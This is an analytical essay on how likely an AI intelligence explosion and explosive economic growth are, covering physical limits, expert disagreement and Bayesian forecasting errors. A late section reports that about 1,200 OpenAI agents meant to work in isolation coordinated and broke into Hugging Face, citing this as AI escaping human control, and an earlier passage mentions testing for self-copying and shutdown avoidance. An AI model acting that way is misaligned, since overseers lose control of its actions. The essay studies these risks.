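In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader suggests that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck to yearly doubling. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment such an economy needs, so the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more chip plants earlier. That requires planning ahead, which an economy can do once it has been growing rapidly for years. In the first year or two after automation, however, the only plants that can open are those already under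 construction, so an intelligence explosion that lasted months would have to rely mostly on existing chips.

### Raw materials

Shortages of raw materials would probably change how people build things before they stopped growth. Binder calculates that the minimal solar design would need more iodine and caesium than current world reserves by the time it supplied 100 trillion watts, five times today's energy use. At fifty times today's use, it would need nearly all copper reserves and 12 million tonnes of tin, against reserves of 6 million. Reserves include only what miners can extract profitably now, and engineers could replace some of these metals. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that likely increases in the cost of mining metals would lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points, from 79%. Oil is a bigger problem because building an economy four times as large would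 use up most of what remains.

### Training runs and experiments

Training runs of three months or more seem to set a minimum time for each round of AI improvement, but part of that length is a choice. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker explains that a developer who waits can train with better algorithms and more computing power, and that companies want finished models quickly. A simple model captures the first reason. If a training run uses the algorithms available when it starts, and their efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the run that achieves the most by a fixed date lasts

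1/g years.

When efficiency triples each year, g is 1.1 and the best length for a training run is about 11 months. If progress were ten times faster, the best length would be about five weeks. Training runs should therefore get shorter during an intelligence explosion, so their present length is poor evidence that each round must take months.

Some experiments are much harder to shorten. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. If a research project takes ten years and two of them are unavoidable waiting, thinking a hundred times faster reduces the total to 2.1 years, a speedup of less than five times. This is the weak-link argument applied to time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a century of progress in a decade, which would be possible only in fields where unavoidable waiting takes up no more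 than a tenth of the time.

Researchers can run many experiments at once, but only if none depends on another's result. They can also replace some experiments with simulations or faster tests. The time saved would vary greatly by field, because research on ageing involves a lot of waiting and mathematics involves almost none. AI research is closer to mathematics, since most of its experiments run on computers and a more efficient program finishes sooner.

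### From possible to likely

No known physical law rules out an intelligence explosion or explosive economic growth. The economy could double every year for about a decade before energy on Earth became a serious limit. But we can't infer from this how likely either is. Supersonic airliners are also physically possible, and Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but people now cross the Atlantic more slowly.

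Bayes' rule shows how much the physics should change a forecast. An explosion can happen only if physics permits it, so once we learn that it does,

new probability = old probability / earlier confidence that physics permits it.

If a person gives explosive growth a 5% chance and is already 90% sure that no physical limit rules it out, calculations confirming this should raise the forecast to only 5.6%. If physical limits were the person's main objection, and they were only 50% sure, the forecast should rise to 10%. Such calculations should therefore change forecasts most for people who had doubted that physics would allow explosive growth.

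Someone who reposted an interview with Binder (Binder, Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) made the same criticism, commenting that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but is very little evidence that one is likely. Binder's result depends on machines being able to do all the necessary work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* says that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation doesn't happen. But it makes it harder for them to accept full automation and still predict 2% growth on physical grounds. They would need to argue that people would choose not to build the machines, or that laws, wars or a lack of buyers would prevent people from building them.

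Sceptics can't derive a probability from distant limits either, since a ceiling 10,000 times present energy use is no reason to expect growth to stop this decade. Nearer obstacles, such as construction times and slow experiments, deserve more attention, but estimates of them are still rare. Epoch AI complains that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular inventions would be. It proposes choosing one technology and estimating how long a given number of AI workers of a given ability would take to build it. It knows of only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

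Epoch AI supports the proposal with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and Arthur C. Clarke later described how three satellites could relay signals around the world. Epoch AI admits that it picked cases that turned out well. Even in these cases, knowing that something was possible did not show when it would happen. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and Clarke's description came about 19 years before such satellites existed.

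## How to weigh the sceptical prior against the specific evidence

Physics permits an intelligence explosion, so the dispute is over how probable one is. Years of argument have changed few minds. Understanding why helps a forecaster combine a sceptical prior with the evidence and avoid mistakes in the arithmetic.

### Argument has not closed the gap

Neither side persuaded the other in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and some readers suspected that the participants had been too busy to take in each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from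 which humanity never recovers. Forecasts of growth address a different question, but both depend on how fast AI could improve and how fast the world could change.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. Participants and organisers also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers might change people's minds.

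The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small shift came from the debate. Six of the experts lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the best cruxes was whether testers would find AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

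Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, so their study shows little about how an undecided person would respond. People in adversarial collaborations also fairly often keep their original views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

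The two groups understood each other well and agreed closely on one long-run forecast. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried expert gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median year of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried experts. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction.

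This looks like a difference in priors. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share a prior can't disagree if they all know each other's final probabilities and know that they all know them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people rarely share a prior. People who start from different priors can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree.

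### What the growth forecasts disagree about

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of AI's effect on growth. In twelve of them, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are 18% and 30%.

The highest forecasts mostly reflect what their models assume about automation. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 2.8-point forecast and the 18% one. The first assumes that AI makes office workers and other cognitive workers about 30% more productive and speeds up innovation a little, while the second assumes that AI will be able to do every task within 20 years. The 30% growth forecast comes from a model called GATE, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe as an attempt to bridge the gap between economists and AI practitioners. Ege Erdil, who was lead author on the GATE paper, said he did not personally expect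 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

If economists and AI experts disagree only because they make different assumptions about automation, they should agree once they are told how capable AI will become. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

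Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for growth under that scenario was only 3.5% a year, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050. Karger and colleagues found that most of the spread in experts' long-run forecasts came from different views about the effects of AI progress rather than about the progress itself. This contradicts Cunningham's view that the main dispute is over how fast AI will improve. Opinions also varied more within each group than between groups.

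A forecast of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with growth models in which machines do nearly everything, unless firms take decades to adopt the machines. The scenario described only what AI could do, so respondents could assume slow adoption. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists mentioned long delays with earlier technologies, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants. Several also noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Much of the forecast therefore seems to be based on history rather than a model.

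The camps are also less clearly divided than Cunningham's list suggests. Anthropic recently published three scenarios, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Even in the scenario Anthropic calls extreme, growth is only about half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

### Weak arguments and stronger measurements

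Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to weak arguments. Its author, a sceptic who took part in the magazine's debate on explosive growth, Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, says people are still making the arguments they made in 2023. The essay uses Jones and Tonetti's model as an example. Under some assumptions growth heads towards infinity, and under others it hardly changes, so readers on both sides can find support for their view in it. People's beliefs about AI and growth come mostly from "a lifetime of evidence" about other things.

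The essay admits that this is nearly circular, because it judges an argument's strength by whether it persuades people. People can also resist strong arguments. But the point about the models is sound. A model that can produce either outcome, depending on numbers nobody knows, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is still useful for showing which numbers to measure.

Measurements have changed more minds than models have. Several forecasters moved their forecasts years earlier in November 2026, soon after METR published its study of Anthropic and AI made striking progress in mathematics. This fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found in 2023: theoretical arguments did not move sceptics, but the sceptics said real demonstrations would change their estimates. However, the new measurements concern AI research, and nobody has comparable data on how an economy responds once AI can do most work.

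### When extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

Williams bases the sceptical prior on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, a claim with a low prior needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio.

Evidence can overcome a low prior without being spectacular, as long as it would be very unlikely to appear if the claim were false. Mathematicians had seen many failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so a new one deserved perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof found with the company's Claude model, and independent checks confirmed it. If such checks pass only one false proof in 100,000, passing them raises the chance that the proof is right from 1 in 1,000 to about 99%.

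No one can check a forecast of an intelligence explosion that way. A persuasive essay is weak evidence, because so many people have searched for good arguments that some would probably have found persuasive ones even if the forecast were wrong. A measurement that could have come out either way is much stronger evidence, but even METR's result has other possible explanations, such as a one-time gain from reinforcement learning.

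The principle is easy to misuse because "extraordinary" can mean either improbable or strange. Many strange-sounding claims are not especially improbable, and their probability also depends on the period they cover. Suppose a sceptic gives an explosion a 1% chance in any five-year period, which sounds dismissive. Over a century the chance is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

So the sceptic can call an explosion before 2031 an extraordinary claim, but not an explosion before 2126.

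Believers can also misuse descriptions. Someone who sets a high prior because AI has been taking over more of AI research can't cite the same trend as evidence to raise that prior further.

### Karnofsky's reply about the burden of proof

Karnofsky (2021) argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it seems. He goes through several ways of turning the reaction "that's too wild" into a proper argument.

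One version of the sceptical prior is that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history, because there are so many others. If humanity lasts another million years, there will be 10,000 more centuries, and a forecaster who knew nothing else would give ours a 1 in 10,000 chance. Raising that to 20% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 2,500. Karnofsky replies that we have many reasons to think this century is special before we consider AI. Economic growth, for example, is far above its historical average and can't stay there for long.

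The objection also applies to a stronger claim than the one in dispute. AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did without making this the most important century, since later centuries might bring bigger changes. A tiny prior that this is the most important century therefore doesn't imply a tiny prior for transformative AI.

In a 2022 email published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, Karnofsky said that estimates from very general facts, such as how long people have worked on AI, were mainly meant to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". They do that well, since such estimates in Davidson's 2021 report put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 1% to 18%, and even 1% is far higher than 1 in 10,000.

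But rebutting the case for a tiny prior doesn't make a rapid intelligence explosion likely. It also supports forecasts of a distant explosion more than forecasts of one next year. If someone accepts a 20% chance over the next 30 years and spreads it evenly, the chance in the next two years is only 1.3%. Forecasts for 2027 therefore need much more specific evidence than forecasts for "the next few decades".

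Karnofsky also wrote that specific arguments for "later than 2100" were close to nonexistent. That was a fair challenge, but few people were being paid to find such arguments. Economists have since developed the weak-link argument, which makes that case in detail, at least for growth.

The phrase "burden of proof" is a little misleading in forecasting. In court, one side wins by default if the other proves nothing, but forecasting has no such default, because anyone who rejects a 20% chance must still give another probability and defend it.

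### Multiplying too many steps

A sceptic can make almost any forecast look very unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, by dividing the race into six stages and giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump's win alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was flawed because a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than people thought, and so has a better chance in the fourth.

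The same thing can happen with an intelligence explosion. Suppose it needs five steps, and AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. If it is easy, each step has a 95% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 50% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 72.5% chance. Multiplying five of these gives

0.725⁵ ≈ 20%,

but the correct answer is the average of the two cases:

(0.95⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 ≈ 40%.

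The first calculation is off by a factor of two because it treats the steps as independent when they largely depend on the same unknown fact. Long chains can also leave out alternative routes. For instance, if experiments on small models are uninformative, a company might buy more chips.

Multiplying probabilities is still right when each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and refusing to multiply is just as bad a mistake. If five steps each have a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five is only 59%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried experts put more trust in multi-step arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. A reasonable compromise is to use a few large steps and to ask at each one what the world would be like if the previous steps had happened.

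### Counting the same evidence twice

Believers more often make the opposite mistake, which is to multiply likelihood ratios as if each piece of evidence were new. Suppose someone gives odds of 1 to 100 that an intelligence explosion will happen within ten years, and then considers three findings:

- AI progress at a leading company has sped up, mostly because of AI (likelihood ratio 10).
- Time horizons have been doubling faster (5).
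- Well-informed forecasters have moved their dates forward (3).

These ratios are invented, and 10 is generous. If the findings were independent, the ratios would multiply to 150 and the odds would become 150 to 100, a probability of 60%.

The findings aren't independent. The same AI models produced the first two, and the forecasters changed their dates partly because of those two. The weight of each finding depends on how much more probable it is on one view than on the other, given everything already counted. The evidence may also have been filtered before it reached the public, as METR's study of Anthropic was.

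| Evidence | Ratio at face value | Ratio after selection and overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress inside a company | 10 | 6 |
| Faster-doubling time horizons | 5 | 1.7 |
| Forecasters' new dates | 3 | 1.2 |
| All three | 150 | 12 |
| Probability, from odds of 1 to 100 | 60% | 11% |

The last column halves the evidence on a logarithmic scale, which means replacing the combined ratio of 150 with its square root, about 12. Nobody knows whether half is the right discount. But the example shows that a forecaster who accepts every finding and every ratio can still get 11% instead of 60% by allowing for overlap between the findings.

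The list also leaves out evidence against an explosion, such as the lack of any clear effect on economic growth so far and the possibility that experiments will need more chips. If this evidence as a whole is half as probable when an explosion is coming as when it isn't, the 11% falls to 6%.

Sceptics can also double-count. If someone sets a low prior because earlier AI forecasts failed, and then discounts today's evidence because AI forecasters have a bad record, they are using the same failures twice. Likewise, disagreement among economists can be a reason for a low prior or evidence against the claim, but not both.

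### Which disagreement matters most

The next table varies the prior and the discount together. Each column shows how much of the evidence survives on the logarithmic scale.

| Prior odds | All of it (ratio 150) | Three quarters (43) | Half (12) | A quarter (3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 13% | 4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 to 100 | 60% | 30% | 11% | 3% |
| 1 to 20 | 88% | 68% | 38% | 15% |
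| 1 to 10 | 94% | 81% | 55% | 26% |

Multiplying the prior odds by ten changes the final odds exactly as much as a new finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. The more important disagreement is therefore the one that covers the wider range. The odds differ by a factor of 100 between the table's top and bottom rows, and by a factor of 43 between its first and last columns. Two people whose prior odds are 1 to 100 and 1 to 20 differ by only a factor of five, so they should spend their time on how independent the evidence is.

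A forecast of explosive growth requires more than an intelligence explosion, and people disagree more about some parts of it than others. Suppose a sceptic and a believer give these probabilities, each conditional on the event in the row above.

| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research within ten years | 60% | 90% |
| That causes an intelligence explosion | 20% | 50% |
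| The explosion leads to 30% annual growth | 5% | 50% |
| All three | 0.6% | 22.5% |

The believer's final figure is about 37 times the sceptic's. Their disagreement about automation accounts for a factor of 1.5, the explosion for 2.5 and the economic response for 10. If new measurements completely convinced the sceptic that automation was coming, the sceptic's final figure would rise from 0.6% to only 1%.

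The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Karger and colleagues found among real experts, who disagreed more about the effects of highly capable AI than about its arrival. This pattern helps explain why the debate over growth makes so little progress. The best evidence is about automation, where the two sides disagree least. There is hardly any direct evidence about the economic response, so people's forecasts of it depend mostly on their priors.

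### What each side should concede

Williams leans towards scepticism but knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and says that sceptics must therefore allow that the believers might be right. Williams also expects a responsible sceptic to accept that AI is improving quickly, and not to predict confidently that current methods are about to stop working. The recent record of forecasts about AI's abilities favours the believers.

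A sceptic who accepts all this can still think an explosion improbable, but would find it hard to defend a probability far below 1% for the next ten years. Defending one would require both prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 and a heavy discount on the evidence. The sceptic should also say in advance what would change the estimate. One good test would be whether a company kept speeding up as its AI workforce grew while its stock of chips stayed the same.

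Believers should concede that being right about the direction of change doesn't show they are right about its speed. Nearly all participants in the 2023 study expected very powerful AI this century, but the two groups' median dates for AI replacing humans as the dominant force were four centuries apart. Believers should also stop counting forecasts built on the same METR data as independent confirmations. And they shouldn't extend their confidence about AI research to the economy, since AI companies' own measurements provide little evidence about it.

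### Whether the explosion is the right question

Smith reports that almost every AI safety discussion in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. Smith increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

Some dangers don't depend on an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues use this as an example of how AI systems can escape human control, and it happened at today's pace of progress. An AI system that can help design a dangerous virus is equally dangerous whether the ability took ten months or ten years to develop.

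The pace affects how well people can respond. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Even if AI speeds up the design of both, the defence still takes longer. In computer security, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI, so an explosion would matter less. Smith's doubt therefore seems right about whether there is a problem, but not about how much time people would have to deal with it.

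### Preparing for a modest probability

A government doesn't need to think an explosion likely before it prepares for one. Preparation is worth its cost if

probability of an explosion × loss that preparation would prevent > cost of preparing.

Suppose a country can set up reporting rules and emergency plans for $200 million, and these would prevent $20 billion of damage if an intelligence explosion happened. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the probability of an explosion is above 1%. At 11%, the expected benefit is $2.2 billion, or 11 times the cost. At 0.6%, it is $120 million, and the country should spend its money elsewhere unless the measures would also be useful without an explosion, as many would be.

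The sceptics in the 2023 study mostly accepted this reasoning, so people may still agree on what to do even if they never agree on a probability. One sceptic called a 1% risk high. Another said that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance.

Waiting for better evidence is risky because an explosion could outpace normal policymaking. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They also suggest requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending between staff and computing. These reports would be fairly cheap and would supply the figures needed to estimate whether the feedback loop can sustain itself.

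Measures with larger downsides need a higher probability to justify them. Halting AI development for years would delay new medicines and other benefits, so the break-even probability could be 10% or 30% instead of 1%. The decision can then depend on whether the right estimate is 11% or 60%. People can also use the formula to justify almost anything by multiplying a large enough loss by a tiny, made-up probability. The result is only as reliable as the probability estimate, and people's answers about very small risks can change by a factor of thousands with the wording of the question.
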